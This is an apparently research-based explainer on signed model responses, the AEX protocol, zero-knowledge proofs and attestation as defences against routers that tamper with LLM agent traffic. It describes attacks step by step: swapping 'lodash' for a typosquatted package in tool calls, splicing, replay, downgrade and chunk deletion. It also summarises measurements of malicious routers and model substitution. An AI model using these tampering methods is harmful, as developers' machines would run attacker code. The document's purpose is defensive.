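# Signed model responses and zero-knowledge proofs as checks against tampering between an AI model and its user

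## The path a model's response takes, and the tools for checking it

Users mostly access large language models over the internet. They send a request to a provider, the organisation that runs the model, and it sends back a response. Both messages often pass through machines that neither the user nor the provider owns, and some of those machines can read and change the response before a person or program acts on it. Cryptographers and AI companies have proposed two checks against such tampering. The provider can digitally sign each response, and the user's software then verifies the signature. Or the provider can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that a particular model computed the response.

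Tampering matters more now that many responses contain instructions for software. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's responses and sends back the results. These actions arrive as tool calls, structured parts of the response that specify a command to run, a file to edit or a service to call. A person may notice something wrong with an altered sentence, but an agent will run an altered command. A coding agent usually has the same permissions on the machine as the developer who started it.

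### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent on her laptop to fix a project that no longer builds. The agent sends her prompt, some of the code and a list of the tools it can use to an address that need not be the provider's. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single setting, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, sends requests to a different address, according to Anthropic's documentation. Most comparable software has a similar setting. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers. They counted 25 agents and chat programs where a custom address would make sense, and 23 of those accept one or let users supply their own key.

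The other address belongs to a router, which here means any intermediary that ends one encrypted connection, holds the traffic in plain text and opens another. Its operator may call it a relay, a proxy, a gateway or a reseller. Many companies run their own. Anthropic's *LLM gateway configuration* lists central key management, spending limits, compliance logs and the ability to switch between providers as reasons to do so. Third parties run other routers, which developers use for lower prices or to get around regional restrictions.

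The router checks the developer's credential, picks one of its own accounts with the provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this brokering in detail. The provider runs the model and returns the response to the router, which relays it to the laptop, usually piece by piece as the model generates it. The router also counts the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for billing.

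To install a missing library, the model responds with a sentence of explanation and a tool call to run `npm install lodash`, which fetches a common JavaScript library from npm, the public registry for such packages. The router changes one word, so the laptop receives a tool call to run `npm install lodahs` instead. In this example, `lodahs` is a package that an attacker has published under the real name with two letters swapped, a trick security researchers call typosquatting.

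The altered tool call is well formed, so the agent runs it, and the attacker's code becomes part of the project. The `lodash` command comes from a paper by Xie and colleagues, who point out that a filter that checks only a download's domain would let the swap through, because the false package comes from the same registry as the real one. The agent also has no original to compare with, because it sees only the copy the router delivered.

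In practice, the path can be longer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), which proposes a protocol for signing responses, lists what may stand between a client and a model: gateways, software that inserts default settings or policy text, logging components, protected hardware, and third-party intermediaries that the client has little reason to trust. These all belong to the communication layer, which is everything a request and response pass through between the machine running the model and the program acting on the answer.

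### What encryption on each leg protects

Both connections in the example use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects web browsing. TLS encrypts data while it crosses a connection, detects any change to it on the way, and lets the client check the server's identity with a certificate. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, 2024), an internet standard for signing web messages, gives as a reason for further protection that TLS guarantees integrity only over a single connection, while the path between a client and an application may consist of several.

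| Point on the path | Plain text visible? | Role in the encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the laptop | Yes | One end of the first TLS connection |
| Network between laptop and router | No | First connection |
| Router | Yes | Ends the first connection and opens the second |
| Network between router and provider | No | Second connection |
| Provider | Yes | Other end of the second connection |

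The agent checks the router's certificate, and the router checks the provider's. Both certificates are valid, but the agent never checks anything that comes from the provider. The router decrypts the provider's response, replaces `lodash` with `lodahs`, and encrypts the altered response for the laptop. TLS protects the altered response on its way to the laptop just as it would have protected the original.

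Stronger authentication on each leg does not change this. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove who they are. This keeps out outsiders but not the router, which is one of the two ends.

Luo and colleagues contrast the router with the classic man-in-the-middle attacker, who has to break a cipher, forge a certificate or hijack network routes to get at the traffic. Users choose to give a router the same access. They intend it to read messages in order to forward them, but it can also alter them. Encrypting everything from laptop to provider would prevent this, but a router has to read at least some fields to route and bill each request. Luo and colleagues therefore favour leaving those fields readable and making changes to the important parts detectable.

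For now, much depends on the operator's good conduct. Anthropic tells operators of Claude Code gateways to pass headers and message bodies through unchanged in both directions, explaining that features break otherwise. Such an instruction helps an honest operator who misconfigures something, but it doesn't stop a dishonest one from tampering. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., April 2026) reported that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between client and model, and that nine of the 428 routers tested were injecting malicious code.

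### Reading, altering, substituting and blocking

A supply-chain compromise attacks a victim through something it depends on. At the communication layer, the attacker controls a component on the path and uses it to interfere with the traffic or spy on it. The attacker may be the component's operator or an outsider who has broken into an honest operator's system. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) counts routers as part of the supply chain of language models because file edits, shell commands and dependency changes all travel through them. Whoever controls a router can therefore change a code repository as well as the text a developer reads.

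Four different events fall under this heading, and the cryptographic checks treat them very differently.

Signatures and proofs can't prevent or detect the copying of data along the path. A router, or anyone who has broken into one, can copy prompts, source code or passwords and forward everything unchanged, so the response can still be genuine and pass every check. The same can happen at the provider. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports planting canary tokens, unique strings whose later use reveals that someone has read them, in two million prompts. This uncovered three breaches at providers, stolen prompts, and ignored settings that should have stopped providers from keeping data. OpenRouter responded by dropping three providers and withdrawing 125 endpoints from its list of services that retain no data, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*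 (2026). It also began checking network paths for requests and responses that providers forward to third parties. Because of such forwarding, even a router's operator may not know the whole route.

The `lodahs` swap is an example of altering. Changing the request is another. If a router adds an instruction to the developer's prompt, the provider returns an authentic response to a prompt she didn't send. A check that covers only the response would miss this change, so Guan's protocol ties each response to the request that the client sent. Cutting a response short also counts as altering if the client treats the fragment as complete.

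Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named, or serving the named model with altered weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what a model does). A router has an obvious motive to charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. Users can't detect the switch from the format of the reply. LiteLLM's *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models*, a tutorial for widely available router software, shows how to put models from OpenAI or Google behind Claude Code while keeping Anthropic's message format. Users who follow the tutorial make the switch knowingly, but a dishonest router could make it without telling them. The provider can also substitute a model, and its signature is much weaker evidence against that.

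Blocking is the one event that no cryptographic check prevents, because whoever carries a message can always decline to deliver it. But a check can make the client reject an altered response, so that altering it has the same effect as blocking it. Xie and colleagues aim for a design in which the machine that hosts the router may force a request to fail but cannot get a client to accept a tampered response as a successful one. For the developer with the broken build, an error message is a nuisance, while the false package is a security breach. For a system that has to act within seconds, a forced failure may itself be serious.

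### The cryptographic tools

A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that Guan's protocol uses, always gives 32 bytes. Changing `lodash` to `lodahs` gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash alone does not stop a router from tampering, because the router can alter the message and compute a matching hash. A stray space also changes the hash, so signing schemes first put the data into one fixed form, a step called canonicalisation.

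A *digital signature* adds a secret called a private key. The provider keeps this key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages. The client must also choose the right public key because, as Guan observes, a client that trusts the wrong signer learns only that that signer signed the message.

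A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. A provider can publish a commitment to its model's weights while keeping the weights secret, but it cannot later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to. A plain hash can serve as a commitment, but if the data is easy to guess, an outsider can hash guesses until one matches. Hashing the data together with a secret random value prevents this.

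*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a *zero-knowledge proof* as a way for one party, the prover, to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the provider is the prover, the client is the verifier, and the statement is that the model behind a given commitment produced a given output from a given input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the same process, in which the provider first commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The guarantee depends on soundness, which means that a false statement has only a negligible probability of passing verification.

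*Hardware attestation* relies on a chip rather than a mathematical argument about the computation. Some processors can run code in a protected region that even the machine's operating system cannot read or modify. The chip hashes the code loaded there and signs a statement containing that hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote client checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. Xie and colleagues use this method to protect the part of a router that handles plain text. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using it on the provider's side, so that only servers shown to be trustworthy can read the data. An attestation only identifies the code, so someone still has to read the code to judge whether it is any good. Physical attacks on the chip can also still leak what the region contains.

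### Which tool addresses which question

The developer might ask who sent the response, whether anyone altered it, and which model computed it. Hashes and commitments are parts of other tools, and she can't answer any of these questions with them alone. The remaining tools compare as follows.

| Tool | Who sent this? | Did anyone alter it? | Which model computed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Identifies the next machine only | Detects changes on one connection | No evidence |
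| Signed response | The holder of the signing key | Detects any change to the signed parts | The provider's word only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | No evidence, unless someone also signs it | Detects a mismatch with the input or output in the proof | The model behind the commitment |
| Hardware attestation | Identifies the code and the type of chip | Only if the attested code protects or signs the response | Only if the attested code also checks the weights |

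A signature exposes the swapped package. The provider signed a tool call containing `lodash`, so the check fails when the laptop verifies the signature against `lodahs`. A signature also catches a router that answers with a cheaper model of its own, since the router cannot produce the provider's signature. This works only if the client requires a signature and has fixed in advance whose key it will accept, a practice called pinning. Otherwise the router can strip the signature off. A provider that swaps the model can still sign the result. Guan states that a signed response does not establish which weights ran, whether the provider added hidden instructions, or whether the answer is true.

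A zero-knowledge proof fills the gap about the weights by showing that the response came from the weights in a given commitment. It would also expose the `lodahs` swap if the client checked it against the request it sent and the tool call it received, because no valid proof would link that request to that tool call. It does not identify the sender, since anyone who holds the weights can run the same computation and produce the same kind of proof. If the weights are public, that includes anyone with enough computing power. The client also needs to get the commitment from a source it trusts. A router that supplies both the commitment and the proof can commit to a cheap model and validly prove that this model answered.

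None of these tools checks whether the command itself is harmful. If a misleading web page had led the model to request `lodahs`, the provider would still have signed the request and the proof would still have verified. Xie and colleagues' design is not meant to defend against harmful tool calls that the model itself produces, and signatures and proofs have the same limit.

Signing a model's files is different from signing its responses. The model-signing library that Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer launched through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lets users check that their files are exactly the ones the developer released. The signature provides no evidence about any response the model later produces or about what a router does to that response.

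## Field measurements of altered responses

Some routers on the open market make changes like the `lodahs` swap. The main evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who sent agent traffic through 428 routers in early 2026. Other researchers have measured whether routers serve the model they advertise, and security companies have traced thefts at routers and providers.

### Malicious code from nine of 428 routers

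Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and in Shopify-hosted shops, and collected another 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of their paper, describes how they tested each router. The researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent, which ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage. They gave the agent tasks that normally lead a model to run shell commands, install packages and edit files. The sandbox executed every returned tool call and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second AI agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

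The researchers also baited the traffic with Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and the key to a wallet holding a little of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. An honest router would not use either. They counted a router as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control. They counted an AWS credential as misused only if someone used it on Amazon's service after it had passed through the router.

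| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Injecting routers made up 2% of the free group and 3.6% of the paid group, but the paid figure reflects only one router in 28, which is far too few to show which group is safer. The wallet lost less than $50. A client that required signed responses would have rejected the altered tool calls from all nine injecting routers, but it would still have lost the AWS credentials.

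A short test could easily miss the two routers with triggers. One began its attack only after 50 requests. The other injected code only into projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was in "YOLO mode", in which it ran commands without asking the user. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other routers may have had conditions that their tests never met, so the count of nine is a minimum for this sample.

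The 2% rate is also a poor guide to routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates dominate the free group. The researchers left out enterprise and invite-only services, so the rate doesn't carry over to a hospital that buys access through an accredited gateway, with a contract and a known operator. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* points out that the survey counts compromised routers without observing the agent that receives the altered response. Liu and colleagues' sandbox ran every command, but an ordinary agent might have asked its user for permission, and the user might have refused.

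### Traffic that strayed onto decoys

An honest router operator can still pass traffic to someone dishonest. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on this. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with router operators. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not tell whether the key was used by router operators, someone further along a chain of resellers, or unrelated people.

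The second experiment used poorly secured routers as decoys, on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, some probably routine scanning. Later, other people's agents began sending real work through the decoys, because someone had added them to working routes. The decoys handled about two billion tokens from 440 Codex sessions. These sessions covered 398 projects or machines and exposed 99 credentials.

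Whoever ran the decoys could have injected a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 (91%), the agent was already running tool calls without asking for approval, so an attacker would not have needed a trigger or any other disguise. These users had ended up on a dubious route, perhaps often because they wanted cheap access, and developers in general may be more careful. But the users could not see where their traffic went. A client chooses only the first router. In one of the paper's examples, a developer buys from a reseller, which buys from an aggregator, which goes through OpenRouter to reach the company running the model.

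### What a client can do without the provider

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router to see how agents would respond. They sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. None checked whether the response had changed on the way. Plainly altered commands reached the agent in a valid form every time, and swapped packages 99.6% of the time. These figures measure whether the agent could read the altered tool call, but a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the call from running.

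The researchers then tried three defences that a client can install without the provider's help. A policy gate refuses any command that downloads from an unapproved domain or installs an unapproved package. Anomaly screening scores how suspicious each tool call looks. A log records requests and responses so users can later identify which sessions passed through a bad router.

| Defence | Altered command | Swapped package | Triggered attack | False alarms |
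|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Not applicable |

The gate's perfect score should be read cautiously because the researchers' own scripts generated all the test commands, and because every attack got past the gate when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about it. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that the paper is also inconsistent about what the gate checks. One passage describes a gate that checks only domains, which would let the `lodahs` swap through, but the version that scored 100% also used a list of approved packages. Such a list needs constant updating, and every legitimate package missing from it causes a false alarm.

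Anomaly screening did worse, catching 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%. A misspelled package name looks much like any other package name, so it is hard to detect with such a filter. None of the three defences can compare a tool call with the provider's original, which is why Liu and colleagues call on providers to sign their responses.

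### A second survey, with no confirmed injection

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers in October 2026 and found no injected code. They studied a different part of the market. Their routers had English websites, took credit cards or PayPal, and sold access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both.

In two rounds, Wu and colleagues asked each router for help with code and software set-up, and screened 3,332 responses for odd packages, commands and web addresses. An automatic filter flagged 91. Two of the researchers read each one in context and, after settling three disagreements, judged all of them harmless. If the responses were independent, the true rate of injections that this method can confirm would be below 0.09%, with 95% confidence, but the researchers warn that responses from the same router are probably not independent.

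Counting routers makes more sense. If 2.1% of routers inject code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a random set of 20 will contain no injecting router about two times in three, so the two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues also sent only single, harmless requests, planted no credentials and never ran a tool call, so they would have missed a router that attacks only agents at work.

The researchers did find other discrepancies. Many requests carried a setting that forbids tool calls, but four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls anyway, 24 of them from one router. The official services returned none. The calls would have done no harm, because they named a dummy tool that the researchers had declared but never meant to use. The problem disappeared in the second round. The routers may have dropped the setting, altered the response or garbled it while converting between formats.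 Whatever the cause, an agent relying on that setting would have received a tool call it had forbidden.

Some routers also reported far more input tokens than the official service. For one question, the official service reported 36, while three routers reported about 4,400. A surplus that large could come from long hidden instructions that a router adds to each request, or from false accounting. Five routers reported surpluses above 4,000 tokens, and one reported nearly 60,000. At the six routers where Wu and colleagues could compare account balances before and after the test, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent, and one of these routers was billing customers for its surplus. If the surplus consists of hidden instructions, the routers were altering requests, which a signature on the response alone would not detect.

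### Whether the named model answered

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of model substitution. They chose 25 questions per model that the advertised model usually answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. They asked each question five times through both the router and the official service. Accuracy differed enough to flag nine of the 20 routers. These included seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the study does not establish that cheap routers are worse.

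Some of the differences were large. One router answered 41% of the questions correctly under the name Claude Opus 5, while the official service answered all of them correctly. Other differences were small or unstable. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six routers were flagged again, but seven of the 35 router-model pairs had gained or lost a flag.

The researchers do not conclude that any of these routers swapped the model, because added instructions, refusals or stored answers can also lower a score. A router that passes the test may still have swapped some answers. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, and the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

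Fingerprinting tries to identify the model itself by sending it specially written prompts and comparing its answers with those of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied it to shadow APIs, their term for unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the provider does not sell it, without disclosing where they send requests. The term excludes routers that disclose this, such as OpenRouter.

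Zhang and colleagues first asked who uses such services. In papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 of them through a shadow API. They then searched public code for the same addresses and identified 17 services that appear in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who give no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results, so experiments that relied on them could no longer be repeated.

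They then tested 24 endpoints, each offering one model, at three of the more popular services. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, failed the fingerprint check, and the answers from another three differed substantially from the official model's. The failure rate can't be extended to the other 14 services. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service but about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs.

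Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as probabilistic evidence of substitution rather than proof, and they draw no conclusion about the operator's intent. They also could not tell whether a service changes models from week to week. Signed responses would have let them check, without statistics, whether an answer came from the named provider.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can also compromise router software, and its operator may not notice. On 24 March 2026 someone uploaded two altered releases of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both releases contained code that searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and server login keys. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

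The first release appeared at 10:39 UTC and the second soon after, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*. LiteLLM's staff and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00. LiteLLM still advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a bug in the attackers' code exposed the attack. A plugin in an engineer's code editor depended on LiteLLM and automatically downloaded the new version, which contained the malicious code. The bug made that code start copies of itself repeatedly until the machine crashed. The engineer traced the cause with Claude Code's help, and FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI. Without the crash, the theft could have gone on for much longer.

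Sources disagree about how the attackers compromised LiteLLM. Liu and colleagues blame dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* repeats this. LiteLLM believes the attackers stole its publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building releases. LiteLLM's explanation is more convincing because it fits FutureSearch's observation that the altered package went straight to PyPI, with no matching release in LiteLLM's public code.

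Liu and colleagues cite the incident as an example of large-scale code injection. It is good evidence that outsiders can take over router software, but neither LiteLLM nor FutureSearch reports that the attackers altered any model responses. Signed responses would not have prevented the theft, which took place on the machines where people had installed the package.

More ordinary precautions did help. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs) were unaffected, because that image fixes the version of each component. LiteLLM has since begun to sign these images, so operators can check the software before they run it. Running a router in-house still carries its own risks. In October 2026 a public database added eleven LiteLLM vulnerabilities. Until LiteLLM fixed it in August, one of them let any logged-in user make the router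 send its provider credentials to an address the user chose.

### Prompts that leaked from providers

Attackers can also steal data at the inference provider. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how Moore, working for the security company Dragos, looked for such leaks with the two million canary prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake AWS credentials for an empty account. When someone tried to log in with one of the credentials, the researchers could work out which prompt that person had read. Liu and colleagues had used the same kind of bait to catch routers.

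Moore published the findings on 19 November 2026, and OpenRouter announced its response three days later. OpenRouter says the research showed no breach of its own systems. It took 125 endpoints off its list of services that retain no data, but it removed some of them as a precaution, so the researchers caught fewer than 125. The endpoints must pass validation before returning to the list. OpenRouter says it has notified all customers who may be affected, but by 1 December it had not named the three providers it dropped.

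A canary, such as a planted AWS credential, reveals thefts that signatures and proofs cannot, but only if the thief uses it. It does not detect a provider that secretly stores prompts, or a thief who keeps the source code but ignores the credential.

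## What a signed response proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key linked this output to this request. How much this protects the client depends on who holds the key. If the provider holds it, the client can detect changes anywhere on the communication layer. Guan also lets a trusted gateway sign in the provider's place. That signature covers only the path from the gateway to the client, so a response altered before it reached the gateway would still get a valid signature.

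### The security definition

A signature scheme generates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. Sign(*sk*, *m*) gives the signature *σ* on a message *m*, and Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) accepts or rejects the signature.

Cryptographers define security as a game. An attacker receives *pk* and may ask for signatures on *q* messages, m₁ to m_q, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker then has to produce a new message m\* with a valid signature σ\*. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has at most a negligible probability ε of winning:

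```
Pr[ Verify(pk, m*, σ*) accepts  and  m* ∉ {m₁, …, m_q} ] ≤ ε
```

This property is called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. "Existential" means that any new message counts as a forgery, even a meaningless one.

A malicious router can come close to choosing what gets signed. It has its own accounts with the provider, so it can ask the model to repeat a text and receive the provider's signature on the reply.

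Even a perfectly unforgeable signature scheme does not stop a router from delivering an old response with its old signature, because the definition does not count reuse as forgery. The protocol around the signature has to prevent this. The definition also puts no limit on what the key holder may sign, and no protocol of this kind can solve that problem.

### Building a scheme step by step

If the provider signs the bytes of the response containing the `npm install lodash` tool call and the router changes the package name to `lodahs`, the signature no longer matches.

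The signature also stops matching when an honest router harmlessly reformats the response. Most model services use JSON, a text format made of named fields. A router that reads a JSON response and writes it out again may change the order of the fields or the spaces between them. A developer who gets a false alarm every few minutes will probably turn the check off.

Canonicalisation prevents these false alarms. Guan uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written, so `1.0` and `1` come out the same. Guan also requires field names to be unique, because if a response contained the same field twice, the verifier might check one copy while the agent ran the other.

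A canonical form can also discard too much. DKIM, the standard for signing email, has a "relaxed" setting that shrinks any run of spaces within a line to one space, according to the rules quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2008). This is reasonable for email, but in Python code the spaces at the start of a line determine which block it belongs to. Under DKIM's relaxed rules, an attacker could move a line out of a safety check by changing eight leading spaces to four, and the signature would still verify. JCS doesn't change the text inside each field, so the same edit would break the signature.

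The provider next hashes the canonical response and signs the 32-byte hash. Nothing ties the response to the developer's request, so the router can still deliver a genuine response that belongs to a different request, which is called splicing. For example, the router can use its own account to ask the model for a tool call that runs `npm install lodahs`. The provider signs the result, and the router delivers it to the developer.

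To prevent splicing, the provider signs the hash of the request together with the hash of the response. The laptop still has the request it sent, so it can hash that request and compare the result with the signed request hash.

Replay is still possible when a client sends the same request more than once. Suppose a nightly job asks the model to choose a safe version of each package, with exactly the same prompt every night. The router could store Monday's signed response and return it on Friday, after someone has found a security hole in one of the chosen versions. Both hashes would match. A nonce, a fresh random value that the client puts into each request, makes Friday's request hash different from Monday's. The scheme is now:

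```
r = SHA-256(canonical(request, nonce))
o = SHA-256(canonical(response))
σ = Sign(sk, r ‖ o)
```

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The laptop computes *r* from its own request and *o* from the response it received, then checks σ with the provider's public key.

Even with a nonce, a router could forward the same request and nonce five times and deliver whichever of the genuine answers its operator prefers. The provider could stop this only by recording nonces and refusing requests that reuse them.

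The router can also delete σ in a downgrade attack, which works if the client assumes that an unsigned response comes from an older service that doesn't sign, and therefore accepts `lodahs`. Or it can sign the altered response with its own key and point the client to the matching public key. The client can prevent both attacks by pinning.

### How AEX binds the request

AEX (Attestation Extension), which Guan published in March 2026, builds these steps into the JSON format that OpenAI and many compatible services use. The client adds an `attestation` field to its request, and the issuer, Guan's term for whoever signs, adds a field with the same name to the response. All other fields keep their usual meaning. The protocol uses SHA-256 for hashing, and every implementation must support Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm.

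Routers often have good reasons to change parts of a request, for example to add an identifier for tracing errors. AEX therefore lets the client choose which top-level fields the signature protects.

| Binding mode | Fields the request hash covers | What a router can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| `full` | All except `attestation` | Nothing else in the request |
| `top_level_exclude` | All except those the client names | The named fields |
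| `top_level_include` | Only those the client names | Every field the client didn't name |

The hash also covers the choice of mode, so a router can't switch to a weaker one.

In the `top_level_include` mode, the hash input also lists any named fields that were missing from the request. If the client names `tool_choice`, a setting that can force or forbid tool calls, but leaves it out of the request, the client's hash input records the field as absent. If a router then inserts `tool_choice` to force a tool call, the provider computes a different hash and the client detects the mismatch. If the four routers that returned forbidden tool calls in Wu and colleagues' tests had removed the setting, a signature covering it would have revealed that too.

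With `top_level_include`, the client may forget to include a field. If it names only the messages and the model, the router is free to change the list of tools. Excluding a few harmless fields is safer, because the hash then covers any unexpected field that a router adds.

Clients can also mark the attestation as `required`, which means a service that can't sign should return an error instead of an unsigned response. But the request hash does not cover this flag, so a router can remove it, receive an ordinary unsigned response and pass that on. The flag therefore helps with honest services that lack AEX, but the client must reject unsigned responses itself to be protected against a dishonest router.

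### Receipts for intermediaries that may rewrite

Some intermediaries have permission to change the content. A hospital's gateway might add a privacy instruction to every prompt and remove patients' names from every response. With a plain signature, the client could not tell these changes from tampering.

Under AEX, the gateway signs a receipt containing hashes of the request before and after the gateway changed it. The provider includes the receipt in its attestation, along with a hash of the request it finally used, which Guan calls the effective request. The client checks that the receipts form an unbroken chain from the request it sent to the effective request, that it trusts each signer, and that the nonce and binding mode stayed the same.

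In AEX, the provider signs a receipt for its complete original output, each intermediary that rewrites it signs another, and the final issuer signs the version the client receives. Each receipt also records whether the output was a stream or a single object, because AEX hashes these differently.

The client sees only hashes of the earlier versions, so it can't read what an intermediary removed or added. If the hospital's gateway replaced `lodash` with `lodahs`, it could sign a valid receipt for the change. The receipt would identify the gateway as the source of the change, which would help an investigation but would not stop the command from running. A client that runs tool calls should therefore accept output receipts only from intermediaries it would trust to write the commands.

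### The hash chain for streamed responses

If the provider signed each piece, or chunk, of a streamed response separately, a router could delete one and all the others would still verify. AEX links the chunks in a hash chain:

```
Hᵢ     = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ i ‖ JCS(Cᵢ))
chain₀ = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ r ‖ e)
chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)
```

Here Cᵢ is the chunk in position *i*, *r* is the request hash, and *e* is the hash of the effective request. If nobody rewrote the request, *e* equals *r*. The quoted tags prevent a hash made for one purpose from being accepted as a hash made for another. The provider signs the last value in the chain and attaches the signature to the final chunk.

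Suppose the model wants to run `npm install --ignore-scripts lodash`. The middle option prevents packages from running their own code during installation. The response arrives in three chunks, containing `npm install`, `--ignore-scripts` and `lodash`. The provider computes:

```
chain₁ = SHA-256(chain₀ ‖ H₁)
chain₂ = SHA-256(chain₁ ‖ H₂)
chain₃ = SHA-256(chain₂ ‖ H₃)
```

It signs chain₃ and the number of chunks, which is 3. Now the router deletes the second chunk, leaving `npm install lodash`, a valid command without the protection. The laptop receives `lodash` as its second chunk and computes:

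```
H₂′     = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ 2 ‖ JCS(C₃))
chain₂′ = SHA-256(chain₁ ‖ H₂′)
```

The result does not match the signed chain₃, and the laptop has counted two chunks instead of three. To hide the deletion, the router would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash or forge the provider's signature. Swapping, adding or altering chunks fails for the same reason. Moving the whole stream to another request also fails, because chain₀ depends on *r*.

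The chain also detects harmless changes. If an honest router merges two chunks without altering the text, the hashes change and the router needs a receipt.

The final signature arrives at the end of the response, when the agent may already have the complete tool call. The agent can show text to the user as it arrives, but it has to wait to run the tool call until it has verified the signature. For long responses, a provider can add checkpoints, which are signatures on the chain so far. A checkpoint after *k* chunks shows that the first *k* are genuine and in the right order.

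Even the authentic beginning of a response can be dangerous to run. A checkpoint after the first chunk in the example would verify `npm install`, a valid command that installs everything on the project's existing list of packages. If the router cuts the stream there, the client can verify the fragment but lacks the final signature, so it should not run the fragment.

Guan doesn't allow checkpoints on a stream that an intermediary has rewritten, because the provider's checkpoint would cover the start of the original stream and the client might mistake it for a check on the rewritten version. The client therefore has to wait for the end of a rewritten stream before it can verify anything.

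### Finding the key and handling failures

An AEX issuer publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website, ending in `/.well-known/aex-keys.json`. The client downloads them, looks up the key named in the attestation and checks the signature. Issuers keep old keys available for a while after replacing them, so that recent signatures still verify. Guan also advises clients to limit how often they download the list, since an attacker could trigger repeated downloads by sending unknown key names.

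A client that has found a key must still decide whether to trust its owner. Guan suggests that clients either keep a list of trusted issuers or accept an issuer whose address matches the service they are calling. The matching rule is a poor choice for router users. The developer's agent calls the router's address, so under that rule it would accept the router's own signature. The developer therefore needs a list that names the provider.

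AEX gives the client more detail than a simple pass or fail:

| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
| `verified_complete` | Every check passed |
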